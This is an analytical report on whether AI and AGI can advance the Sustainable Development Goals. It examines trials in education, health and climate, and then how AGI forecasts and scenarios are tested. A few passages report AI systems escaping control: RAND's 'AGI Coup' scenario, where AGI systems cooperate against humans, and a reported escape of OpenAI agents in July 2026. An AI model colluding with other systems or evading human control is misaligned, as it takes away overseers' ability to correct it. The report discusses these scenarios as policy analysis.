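In September 2024 Amina Mohammed, the UN's deputy secretary-general, told governments in a speech on building AI capacity that AI "can help accelerate nearly 80 per cent of the SDGs", a figure UN officials often cite. The figure seems to come from a count of published studies, which is a poor guide to how much AI could do for any of the goals.

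### Where the 80 percent comes from

Mohammed credited "recent studies" without naming them. The most likely source is *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, in which Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2020) judged that AI could help with 134 of the 169 targets (79 percent) and hinder 59 (35 percent). In *AI in Action*, a Google research brief, Gosselink, Brandt and colleagues (2024) attribute the 134 targets to the UN's economic and social department, but their footnote cites Vinuesa and colleagues' academic paper. Attributions like this could have turned the count into a UN figure.

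Mohammed also referred to goals, whereas Vinuesa and colleagues had counted targets. They found that AI could help with some targets under each of the 17 goals, so a count of goals would have given 100 percent. The United Nations now says on its AI web page only that AI could help accelerate progress on the goals, and gives no percentage. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, uses a figure of 70 percent of targets, but for digital technology in general.

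Ten researchers wrote the 2020 paper and served as its experts. For each target, they looked for published evidence that AI could help or hinder it. One or more of them searched the literature on each goal, and a colleague who had not taken part in that search challenged the results until they all agreed. They needed only one published study to count a target, and they accepted laboratory results. They defined AI broadly enough to include face recognition and weather forecasting, and they finished almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, so the count has little to do with AGI.

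The two lists have 193 entries in total, so at least 24 of the 169 targets are on both. One is ending extreme poverty. AI can find poor areas in satellite images, but it could also leave poor people behind by raising the qualifications that jobs require.

Vinuesa and colleagues also weighted each target by the strength of its best evidence, from 1 for a rigorous study with generalisable results to 0.25 for speculation. This reduced the share of targets that AI could help from 79 to 71 percent, and the share it could hinder from 35 to 23 percent. They warn that researchers and companies prefer to publish positive results, that harms may take longer to appear, and that many of the positive studies used prototypes or small datasets. They found few examples from countries without strong AI research.

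Even a perfect count of the targets that AI helps would not measure how much it helps them. If AI made it 1 percent cheaper to map slums, the housing target would count once, just as the infectious disease target would if AI ended malaria. An AI that made a trivial difference to 134 targets would score far higher than one that ended extreme poverty and did nothing else.

*Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people and their impact*, a later systematic review, linked 44.4 percent of the adopted uses it identified to industry and infrastructure and 27.2 percent to health. It linked none of those uses directly to the goals on poverty, gender equality, clean water, clean energy or life on land, although Vinuesa and colleagues had found that AI could help with every target for poverty, water and energy. The review's categories are strict, since a tool that raises farm incomes might reduce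 poverty indirectly, but the two studies still show that AI's possible uses can differ widely from its common ones.

### Four years to go

The goals have about four years left. According to the United Nations' *Key Messages The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026), 139 targets have enough data to show a trend:

- 36 percent, or about 50 targets, are on track or making moderate progress
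- 49 percent, or about 68, are moving too slowly
- 15 percent, or about 21, are worse than in 2015.

The first group includes targets the world will probably miss. In a separate assessment, the Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a research network set up under the UN, projects that countries will achieve only 16 percent of targets by the deadline, according to the Daily Tribune's *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress, global commitment to SDGs holds strong* (2026).

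The world has made real progress on the goals without much help from AI. Since 2015, nearly 1 billion people have gained access to safely managed drinking water, and the share of people online has risen from 40 to 74 percent. But one person in ten still lives in extreme poverty, and none of the targets for gender equality is on track.

### Trials in schools

Randomised trials can separate the effect of an AI tool from everything else that affects pupils, but few exist. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, of which only 52 could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

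A trial in Türkiye shows that AI's effect on learning depends on how students use it. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand secondary school students one of two AI tools, or neither, while they practised mathematics. According to the United Nations scientific panel, an ordinary chatbot raised performance during practice by 48 percent, and a tutor that gave hints instead of answers raised it by 127 percent. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the tutor did about as well as that group. A school that measured only performance during practice would have judged both tools successful.

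Students learned more in two other trials. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study, reports on an after-school programme in Benin City, Nigeria, where several hundred secondary students used Microsoft's Copilot for six weeks with teachers' guidance. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. *Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) reports on a trial in Delhi that used a lottery to offer about half of 619 students free places at centres with software that adapts to each child's level. After about four and a half months, the lottery winners scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than the other students in mathematics and 0.23 higher in Hindi.

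In both trials, the comparison group got no extra lessons. The gains therefore include the effects of more time and more adult attention, and the software's share of them is unknown. The Delhi software is older than large language models. If it can produce gains this large, a lack of computers, electricity and staff to supervise the children holds many schools back more than a lack of intelligent software does.

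### Trials in clinics

The best-known success in health is a screening programme in India. The United Nations panel reports that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people there for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and has saved thousands of them from losing their sight. It adds that an existing care network made sure patients got treatment. The programme wasn't a randomised trial, so it can't show how many of these patients doctors would have found without AI.

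A small trial in Rwanda tested a similar tool with 275 people who needed to see an eye specialist (Mathenge et al., 2022, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy on Referral Service Uptake in a Low-Resource Setting*). Some got their result from AI on the spot, while others waited several days for a person to read their images. Of those who got an immediate result, 51.5 percent went to the specialist, compared with 39.6 percent of the others. That is a useful gain from faster results alone, but almost half of the people who got an immediate referral still didn't go.

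The largest study of a language model in African primary care, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI assistant at 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. The assistant read the clinician's notes and warned of possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. The share of patients who said they felt better showed no statistically significant difference. Most people who visit such clinics recover anyway, so the study may have been too small to detect one. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, helped carry out the study.

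These results suggest only that AI can improve decisions in clinics that already have staff, medicines and somewhere to refer patients. The United Nations panel similarly warns that "access alone does not equal benefit". None of these trials shows that AI reduces deaths.

### Climate and energy

AI uses energy, but it could also help the rest of the economy use less. Data centres consumed about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world total, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures cited by Marciniak. Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026) put their 2025 consumption at about 485 terawatt-hours. In November the IEA projected that annual consumption would reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities causing about three-quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees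 $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026).

Data centres would use about 3 percent of the world's electricity. If generating each kilowatt-hour released 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide, close to the figure for a typical grid today, they would be responsible for about 400 million tonnes a year, or roughly 1 percent of current emissions from energy. Vinuesa and colleagues cited an earlier estimate that information technology as a whole could need up to 20 percent of the world's electricity by 2030.

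AI could save more emissions than data centres produce, but the savings are much less certain. The IEA estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that wide adoption of existing AI tools in industry, transport and buildings could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes a year by 2035. It expected data centres to emit about 300 million tonnes that year, or 500 million if AI grew especially fast. On these figures, AI would offset those emissions if the world achieved between a fifth and just over a third of the potential saving. Stern and colleagues, in *Green and intelligent* (2025), estimated larger savings of 3,200 to 5,400 million tonnes from power, road vehicles, and meat and dairy.

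Neither figure is a forecast. The IEA saw no momentum towards adoption on the scale it had assumed, and cheaper energy or driverless cars could lead people to use more energy. The savings Stern and colleagues estimate from food depend on people eating less meat. The comparison is also slightly misleading, because the software that produces the savings is often different from the software that needs the data centres. A program that adjusts a factory's heating needs very little computing compared with a leading language model, so a country could have most of the savings without most of the data centres.

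Data centres can have severe local effects even when their global effects are small. Marciniak reports that data centres used 22 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and that projects with existing contracts could raise this to 31 percent by 2034. In Chile, a court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre in February 2024 because the environmental assessment hadn't considered how climate change would affect the local groundwater. Google withdrew the design and said a new one would use air cooling.

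Greenhouse gas emissions reached another record in 2025, although solar and wind power were already cheap in most of the world. AGI might discover better batteries or cheaper ways to make steel, but these inventions would still need investors, power lines and building permits, and governments would still have to close coal plants that employ people.

### What a tool can do and what blocks a goal

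An AI tool can usually supply information, such as a diagnosis, a lesson or a forecast. It advances a goal only if missing information was the obstacle, or if somebody can act on what it provides. For example, the United Nations panel describes hunger warning systems in 12 countries that combine weather, satellite and crop data and release cash before a harvest fails. Evidence from these systems suggests that families eat better and sell fewer of their belongings. The forecasts help officials decide when and where to send the money, but a warning without money would not help families buy food.

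Money is the most obvious shortage. The United Nations estimates that the goals are underfunded by $4 trillion a year and reports that development aid fell by a record 23 percent in 2025. Unmet promises of finance "risk putting many SDG targets beyond reach", according to *Secretary-General's SDG Progress Report Urges Building on Proven Successes*, IISD's summary of the report. Armed conflict is at its highest level in decades and has driven 118 million people from their homes.

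| Obstacle | What AGI might change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Faster growth could raise tax revenue, and some services would become cheaper. | Governments would still decide who gets the money. |
| Power and water supply | It could design cheaper systems and find faults sooner. | People or capable robots would have to build and repair them. |
| Staff | It could give a nurse a specialist's knowledge. | A nurse, or a very good robot, would still have to be there. |
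| Institutions | It could detect fraud and process records faster. | Corrupt officials could switch it off, and lawmakers could still deny women equal rights. |
| War | It could improve warnings and suggest compromises. | Armed groups would have to want peace. |

AGI would help most with staffing, because doctors and teachers are scarce largely because they take years to train. Its effect on funding would depend on how fast it makes economies grow and whether poor countries share in that growth. The last two obstacles are mostly conflicts of interest, so AGI would do less to remove them. For example, providing good tutors would not change a government's reasons for keeping girls out of school.

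### One target in full

The target for maternal health is fewer than 70 deaths per 100,000 live births by 2030. In *Trends in maternal mortality 2000 to 2023* (2025), the World Health Organization and other agencies estimated that about 260,000 women died in 2023, a rate of 197 per 100,000. The rate had been falling by about 1.6 percent a year. If that has continued, it is now about 188 and would have to fall by 22 percent a year for the next four years to meet the target.

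Doctors know how to prevent most maternal deaths. *Too Far to Walk* (Thaddeus and Maine, 1994) describes three delays that explain why women still die: in deciding to seek care, in reaching a clinic, and in getting the right treatment there.

AI can help with the first delay. ARMMAN, an Indian charity, sends recorded health advice to pregnant women and new mothers by phone, but many of them stop listening, and it can't afford to call them all. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate et al., 2022) reports a trial with about 23,000 women in which AI chose whom to call. These calls prevented about 30 percent of the fall in listening that occurred without them. The trial measured whether women listened, which is only indirectly related to whether they survived.

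The second delay is mainly caused by distance, poor roads and the price of transport. AI could help send ambulances to the right village, but it would not make up for a lack of ambulances.

For the third delay, AI can replace some scarce expertise. Stringer and colleagues (2024) found that people with no ultrasound training could use an AI device to date a pregnancy almost as accurately as specialists with expensive machines. But better diagnosis doesn't necessarily save lives. *Routine antenatal ultrasound in low- and middle-income countries* (Goldenberg and colleagues, 2018) describes a randomised trial in which trained local staff provided ultrasound scans at rural clinics in five countries. Women with complications were no more likely to give birth in a hospital, and deaths did not fall.

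Severe bleeding causes about a quarter of maternal deaths, and staff often notice it too late. Gallos and colleagues (2023) tested a way to reduce it without AI, in a trial with more than 210,000 births at 80 hospitals in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Tanzania. They gave midwives a plastic sheet that collects and measures blood, and trained them to give a standard set of treatments at once. Severe bleeding, emergency surgery for bleeding or death from it occurred in 1.6 percent of births, compared with 4.3 percent under usual care. Better information helped staff notice far more of the dangerous cases, but they also had the drugs to treat them.

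A simple calculation shows how the three delays combine. Suppose a woman with a dangerous complication survives only if somebody recognises it, she reaches a hospital in time and the hospital can treat her. Suppose also that each step succeeds 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. The percentages are invented, but the starting death rate is the 2023 estimate.

| Steps that improve from 70 to 95 percent | Women who get through all three | Deaths per 100,000 births |
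|---|---|---|
| None | 34 percent | 197 |
| Any one | 47 percent | 160 |
| Any two | 63 percent | 110 |
| All three | 86 percent | 43 |

A phone-based AGI that recognised nearly every complication would prevent about a fifth of the deaths. If it also made hospital treatment nearly perfect, the rate would still be above the target because some women would arrive too late. Treatment that good would take robots or many more surgeons, as well as blood and drugs. Only the scenario in the last row meets the target, and it depends on transport as much as expertise.

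War makes all three steps harder. The World Health Organization and its partners found that 37 countries affected by conflict or fragile institutions had 25 percent of the world's births in 2023 but 61 percent of its maternal deaths. An AGI could advise a midwife in a war zone but couldn't make it safe for her patients to travel to a hospital.

Even if AGI produced a tax windfall, governments would need years to turn it into clinics and salaries. Midwives commonly train for about three years, so a student who started in 2027 would qualify in 2030. The plastic sheets and the drugs to treat bleeding are already available.

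## How forecasts, scenarios and models of AGI are tested

Researchers can run a trial of an AI tutor or a clinic assistant, but nobody has observed a world with AGI. Claims about its effects on war and development therefore depend on surveys, extrapolated trends, scenarios and models. None of these can prove what AGI would do, but many also predict earlier developments, and enough of the predicted dates had passed by December 2026 to allow some checking.

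### Surveys of experts

The 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which policy papers often cite, is now mainly of historical interest. They asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues when machines would outperform people at every task. The median answer gave a 50 percent chance by 2047, and a 50 percent chance of the full automation of labour by 2116. A year earlier, the median dates were 2060 and 2164. Sarma and colleagues note in their RAND review of forecasting that changing a question's wording, while keeping the definition the same, can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

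A 2023 survey of AI researchers is good evidence of what they believed then but weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, because knowing how to build AI doesn't mean knowing how to forecast it. An analysis of 95 older predictions found that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts' predictions, or from predictions that had already failed.

A newer survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026 the institute questioned AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote in the same article gives a stricter test,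 which is to beat the top human performance.)

The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Because the experts' 2050 date depends on that condition, the overall chance by 2050 is 40 percent, or half of 80 percent. The panel's other figures imply a chance of about 20 percent by 2039 and 60 percent by 2065. Combining medians like this is rough, but by this estimate AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s.

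Forecasters have tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were asked, and both surveys fit this pattern. The median was 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2050 in the 2026 survey, each 24 years away. This may be a coincidence, since the definitions differ and the pattern comes from a small set of predictions, but it is still a reason not to treat 2050 as a measurement.

Question design can also cause less obvious errors. The panel's first round asked what share of its members would eventually pick "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best description of 2030. A forecaster who was certain that 30 percent of members would pick "rapid" should answer 30 percent, but that answer does not mean the forecaster sees a 30 percent chance of rapid progress. The institute revised its report and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out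 an error related to this framing.

### Prediction markets

Forecasting platforms react faster than occasional surveys and reward people for accuracy. On Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. That is earlier than the expert panel's 2050, partly because the definitions differ. A platform has to define AGI as an event that can be checked, and Sarma and colleagues note that the checkable versions are easier to achieve than most broader ones.

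Prices in real-money prediction markets can be misleading as long-range forecasts. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 24 years if AGI exists by then, and a bank account pays 5 percent interest. Even a bettor who was certain AGI would arrive in time would pay only about 31 cents, because 31 cents in the bank would also grow to $1. Anyone who read that price as a probability would wrongly conclude that the bettor thought AGI had a 31 percent chance. Few people trade such contracts, so a rich investor with a stake in AI could also move the price cheaply.

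Accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. In a tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially after months of structured discussion, and there are no past cases that could show which group to believe.

### Trends in compute and task length

Some forecasters start from hardware instead of opinion. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain performs, used that to estimate how much computing it would take to train a similarly capable AI, and projected when somebody could afford it. Her median estimate was around 2050. Later analysts who used newer trends in similar models got dates around 2030.

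Estimates of the brain's computation differ by several orders of magnitude, and how much this affects forecasts of AGI depends on how fast compute grows. The compute behind the largest training runs has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth, an error of a factor of 1,000 moves the forecast date of AGI by only about four years. If spending stopped rising and compute grew only through better hardware, by a factor of roughly 1.5 a year, the same error would move the date by 17 years. Forecasts based on these estimates also assume that enough compute produces AGI. That assumption would be shown to be wrong if companies reached the predicted amount and AGI didn't appear.

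METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete, based on how long skilled people take to do them. The task length at which AI succeeds 50 percent of the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. It was nearly five hours for the best model METR had tested by December 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey shows how hard it is for forecasters to keep up with this trend. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80 percent success. The median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Experts gave even odds of AI reaching eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters gave even odds of it doing so by 2028. If the 80 percent measure also doubles every seven months,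 it will pass eight hours in early 2027.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses METR's measurements to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. Its best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his forecast for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030 by late 2025. The group then moved its dates slightly earlier in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Revisions in both directions suggest that evidence is driving the forecast, but they also mean that anyone scoring the group's accuracy has to choose one dated version.

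### The benchmark problem

A test of AI ability is most useful before anyone tries hard to pass it. When MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, came out in 2020, GPT-3 answered about 43 percent correctly, compared with about 90 percent for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in 2023, after which the leading models' scores were so close that the test was of little use for comparing them.

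High scores may also mean that a model has seen the questions. When researchers removed one of the answer options from MMLU questions, GPT-4 supplied the missing option 57 percent of the time. Developers are sometimes involved in the tests as well. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned this only when OpenAI announced a result. Unsolved problems avoid this difficulty because they have no published answer to memorise. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is therefore better evidence of mathematical ability than any benchmark score.

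Good scores don't establish how useful a system is at work. In a METR trial with the tools of early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used AI, yet believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Today's agents are far stronger, so the 19 percent figure is out of date. But the programmers misjudged their own speed, so asking engineers how much AI helps them may still be an unreliable way to measure progress.

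Uneven ability makes it harder to tell how close AGI is. A system that beats people in 80 percent of fields might need one more year or twenty to reach AGI, depending on what the other 20 percent contains. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in compute and investment fairly robust signals of direction, but specific dates the least reliable product of AGI forecasting.

### RAND's eight futures

Scenario writers try to describe what could follow from AGI without predicting when it will come. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, published by RAND in July 2025, Pavel, Ke and colleagues describe eight scenarios that vary in how many developers have AGI and in who gains power from it. They reviewed the literature, drafted the scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and foreign-policy thinkers, and revised them.

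| Outcome | Several developers | One leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: allies adopt AGI quickly and keep chips from their rivals. | *The New '90s*: Washington controls AGI, and everyone else trails by more than a year. |
| US rivals gain | *Cold War 2*: China draws level, and both countries arm. | *Authoritarian Advantage*: AGI strengthens China's government at home and its influence abroad. |
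| Both lose power | *The Wild Frontier*: AGI spreads to groups outside any state's control. | *The AGI Coup*: AGI systems cooperate with one another and escape human control. |
| AGI stops | *The Corked Bottle*: an accident leads to a treaty that neither side trusts. | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: China risks war rather than fall behind for good. |

Pavel and colleagues describe eight AGI scenarios, one of which ends in war. They chose the scenarios for their impact, not their likelihood, so that count doesn't give the probability of war. They also assumed from the start that AGI is possible and transformative. They mention a ninth possibility, in which the United States and its rivals both gain at the expense of everyone else. This may be the future that matters most for most developing countries, but they don't develop it into a scenario.

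The exercise is useful mainly because it lists the assumptions behind each scenario, which an observer can check. *The New '90s* assumes that rivals are more than a year behind, but the best public Chinese models are only some months behind in December 2026. It also assumes that AI favours attackers, which this year's cyberattacks make more plausible. *The Corked Bottle* assumes an early accident frightening enough to produce a treaty. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July led to open letters and a brief pause at one company but no treaty, so a warning of that size was evidently not enough.

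Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) built their scenarios more systematically in *Advanced AI*, using morphological analysis. They listed the main uncertainties and the values each could take, then kept the combinations that make sense together. One of their five scenarios is a plateau in AI capabilities, which RAND's eight leave out. By contrast, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came from a one-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held with Canada's Privy Council Office. It recommends that governments immediately plan for the most challenging scenarios, though it calls its findings preliminary.

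### Models, analogies and policy games

A formal model shows what follows from its assumptions. Choosing a race model's payoffs after the fact can make it fit almost any behaviour, so a fair test has to fix them beforehand. In two RAND models of the AGI race, one by Abraham and colleagues and a later one by Root, dangers that threaten both rivals can create conditions for cooperation. If two governments both accepted that the danger was grave, could monitor each other and still sped up AGI development, that would count against both models.

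An analogy can also be tested if somebody derives a prediction from it. Those who compare AI to electricity expect decades to pass between adoption and large productivity gains. A clear, lasting jump in national productivity growth by about 2032, ten years after ChatGPT, would show that the comparison had failed. The comparison with nuclear weapons has already failed in one respect. The Soviet Union needed four years to match the first American atomic bomb, while AI developers have been catching up within months. Nobody has been able to test whether AGI would make states as cautious as nuclear weapons have.

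*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, policy games in which someone playing the National Security Advisor leads participants through an acute crisis that is also a step towards a world transformed by AI. The players' advice varied with their definition of AGI and the time they thought they had. To test whether a game's results apply beyond one group of players, the organisers could give several new groups the same definition and the same deadline. If the advice still differed widely, the result would mostly reflect who was playing. If the groups agreed but real officials then acted differently in a similar crisis, the game would have failed as a prediction. Simulated crises in which language models play the leaders need the same check.

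### Past forecasts in December 2026

Miles Brundage's essay in Kreps and colleagues is unusually easy to check because it gives dates. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps gives a range of years for full AGI. *AI and Geopolitics*, an older RAND paper by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), reports a consensus among the experts consulted that China was "highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI".

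| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Brundage, 2025: AI will probably be superhuman in almost all aspects of mathematics and coding by the end of 2025 | Missed. In early 2026 leading models were still well below experts on FrontierMath. By September GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed its hardest tier, but its coding results were uneven. |
| Brundage, 2025: AI will transform cybersecurity by the end of 2025 | Late. The large jumps in AISI's tests came in April and December 2026. |
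| Brundage, 2025: computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply by the end of 2027 | Open. |
| Kreps, 2025: full AGI between about 2040 and 2055 | Open, unless a loose definition of AGI is enough. |
| Experts, 2023: no major Chinese advance | Too vague to score. American models still lead, but the best open-weight models are Chinese. |
| Expert panel, 2025: AI may solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040 | It happened in 2026. |

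Brundage's forecast for mathematics was off by roughly nine months. For a government that needs years to train inspectors, a forecast that gets the direction right but is off by nine months is more useful than one too vague to be proved wrong. His forecast for 2027 will be a harder test because it covers almost all office work, not just fields where a computer can check the answer.

Kreps's window is consistent with the 2026 expert panel's median of 2050. She defines AGI as a system that can reason, learn and plan autonomously across many fields, especially under uncertainty and when the stakes are strategic. Today's agents do some of this, so a reader could argue that her window is already wrong because it is too late. On a stricter reading of her definition, no one can show that the window is too early until 2055. Kreps and Brundage may also disagree less than their dates suggest, since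 he leaves robots out and says that his argument doesn't depend on the term AGI.

The Millennium Prize question shows how to score a probability forecast. A quarter of the experts gave an 81 percent chance, and another quarter gave 30 percent. A common score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event occurs, the first group scores 0.19², or about 0.04, and the second scores 0.7², or 0.49. One question can't show who forecasts well, because that depends on whether, across many questions, events given a 30 percent chance happen about three times in ten.

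The errors go in both directions. Brundage overestimated the pace of progress, while the panel underestimated how soon AI would be able to complete longer tasks. The forecasts that most need testing, those about war and poverty, mostly have no date.

### Are AGI forecasts hype?

Some critics think the lack of dates helps those who promise AGI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes "deep hype" as overpromising about a future so distant and vague that nobody can check the claims now. A company that promises AGI can redefine the goal and keep raising money, whereas one that promises a better insulin fails visibly if the drug doesn't work. Venture capitalists have reason to encourage such hype because they invest in companies long before there are profits, and a grand enough story attracts other investors. The paper argues that the same story also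 leads people to see regulation as obsolete and private companies as the natural guardians of humanity's future.

Sarma and colleagues report that the largest technology companies were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. This spending doesn't independently confirm forecasts of AGI, because the biggest spenders often make the boldest forecasts. Companies may also spend because they fear what will happen if a competitor develops AGI first.

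But a forecaster's motive doesn't make a forecast false. Belsunces Gonçalves doubted in 2025 that AGI was technically feasible, but the mathematical results of 2026 have made at least part of the promise much harder to dismiss. The critique is stronger against claims that AGI will end poverty or guarantee military dominance, which have no deadline and often no stated mechanism.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip was growing steadily became a target for the industry, and Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast that AGI is near may similarly attract investment that speeds its development, and a forecast that a rival is racing to build it may prompt others to do the same. But if governments act on a warning and prevent a disaster, the warning will look wrong, so the absence of a catastrophe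 is weak evidence that the warning was hype.

The main reply to the hype critique is that rare but grave dangers are worth planning for even if the people who describe them exaggerate. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning against the tendency "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". But planning is worthwhile only if the disaster is likely enough. For example, a $1 million plan that would reduce the damage from a $1 billion disaster by a tenth is worthwhile if the chance of disaster exceeds 1 percent.

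The same arithmetic is easy to abuse. Anyone who raises the imagined damage to a million lowers the threshold to 0.001 percent, and can then justify almost any spending or restriction. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that hasty regulation can favour large companies and hold back useful research in ways nobody can measure. They prefer measures that help in many different futures, such as building a government's own ability to test AI. A plan can then be judged by whether it would work, which is usually easier to investigate than the exact probability of the disaster.

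### When to change course

A government can also decide in advance what would make it think again. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for revising plans that assume a long wait for AGI:

- AI completes software projects that would take several weeks, without human help.
- AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Outsiders can test the first fairly easily. Testing the second requires records that only the companies have, so governments would need the companies to agree on a common measure and share the results.

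Different policies need different evidence. Security agencies should respond when a dangerous ability first appears in a laboratory. Labour ministries can wait until jobs and wages change, provided they have already set up unemployment insurance and retraining programmes, which takes years. Support for research shouldn't depend on forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because starting and stopping it is expensive.

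Sarma and colleagues are wary of triggers that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and many tests that researchers expected to stay difficult for years, but no single result changed policy much. A trigger that obliges officials to hold a review within, say, 30 days seems more realistic than one that commits them to a particular law. Yearly reviews would be too slow, since the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 needed two updates that same year.

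### One claim, step by step

No one can assess the claim "AGI will cause a great-power war" until it has a date and some definitions. For example, the date could be 2050, and a great-power war could mean direct fighting between at least two of the United States, China and Russia that kills 1,000 or more soldiers. "Cause" could mean that the war would not have happened without AGI or the expectation of it.

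The most discussed route is a preventive attack, which requires five things to happen in turn. The probabilities below are illustrative, and only the first is based on a survey, in which the panel put the chance of AGI by 2050 at roughly 40 percent. The middle figure is higher because a government might act out of fear before AGI exists.

| Step, if all the earlier ones have happened | Low | Middle | High |
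|---|---|---|---|
| AGI exists, or a great power believes a rival is about to build it | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| That power expects to end up permanently weaker | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| The rivals find no settlement that it trusts | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| It uses force | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| The fighting grows into a great-power war | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| **All five** | **0.02%** | **0.45%** | **5.6%** |

No single step differs by more than a factor of five between the low and high columns, yet the results differ by a factor of about 300. Even in the high column, the chance of a war between nuclear powers is 5.6 percent, or about 1 in 18. That is too low to say that such a war will happen, but high enough to justify a good deal of planning.

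Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is correct only if each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. People often estimate each step as if it were independent of the others, but a single cause can make several steps more likely to occur together. For example, a sudden transition to AGI would frighten rivals more than a gradual one, leave less time to negotiate and make an early attack more tempting.

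Suppose the transition has a 20 percent chance of being sudden. If it is sudden, the last four steps have chances of 70, 70, 50 and 50 percent. If it is gradual, they have chances of 20, 45, 12.5 and 25 percent. Averaged over both cases, these match the middle figures in the table, which are 30, 50, 20 and 30 percent. But the chance that all four steps happen is 12 percent in a sudden transition and only 0.3 percent in a gradual one. With the first step still at 50 percent, the overall chance of war is 1.3 percent, about three times the original answer, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the sudden case. Evidence about how fast AI can improve itself would therefore change this estimate more than another survey about the date of AGI.

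Other routes would add to the total. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated weapons and warning systems react to one another faster than leaders can step in. If a flash war had a separate 0.5 percent chance, the total would rise to about 1.8 percent.

AGI might also prevent wars. If the chance of a great-power war by 2050 would otherwise be 10 percent, and better monitoring and forecasting reduced it by a tenth, AGI would remove one percentage point of risk while adding 1.8, a net increase of 0.8 points. If they reduced it by a fifth, AGI would lower the overall risk by 0.2 points.
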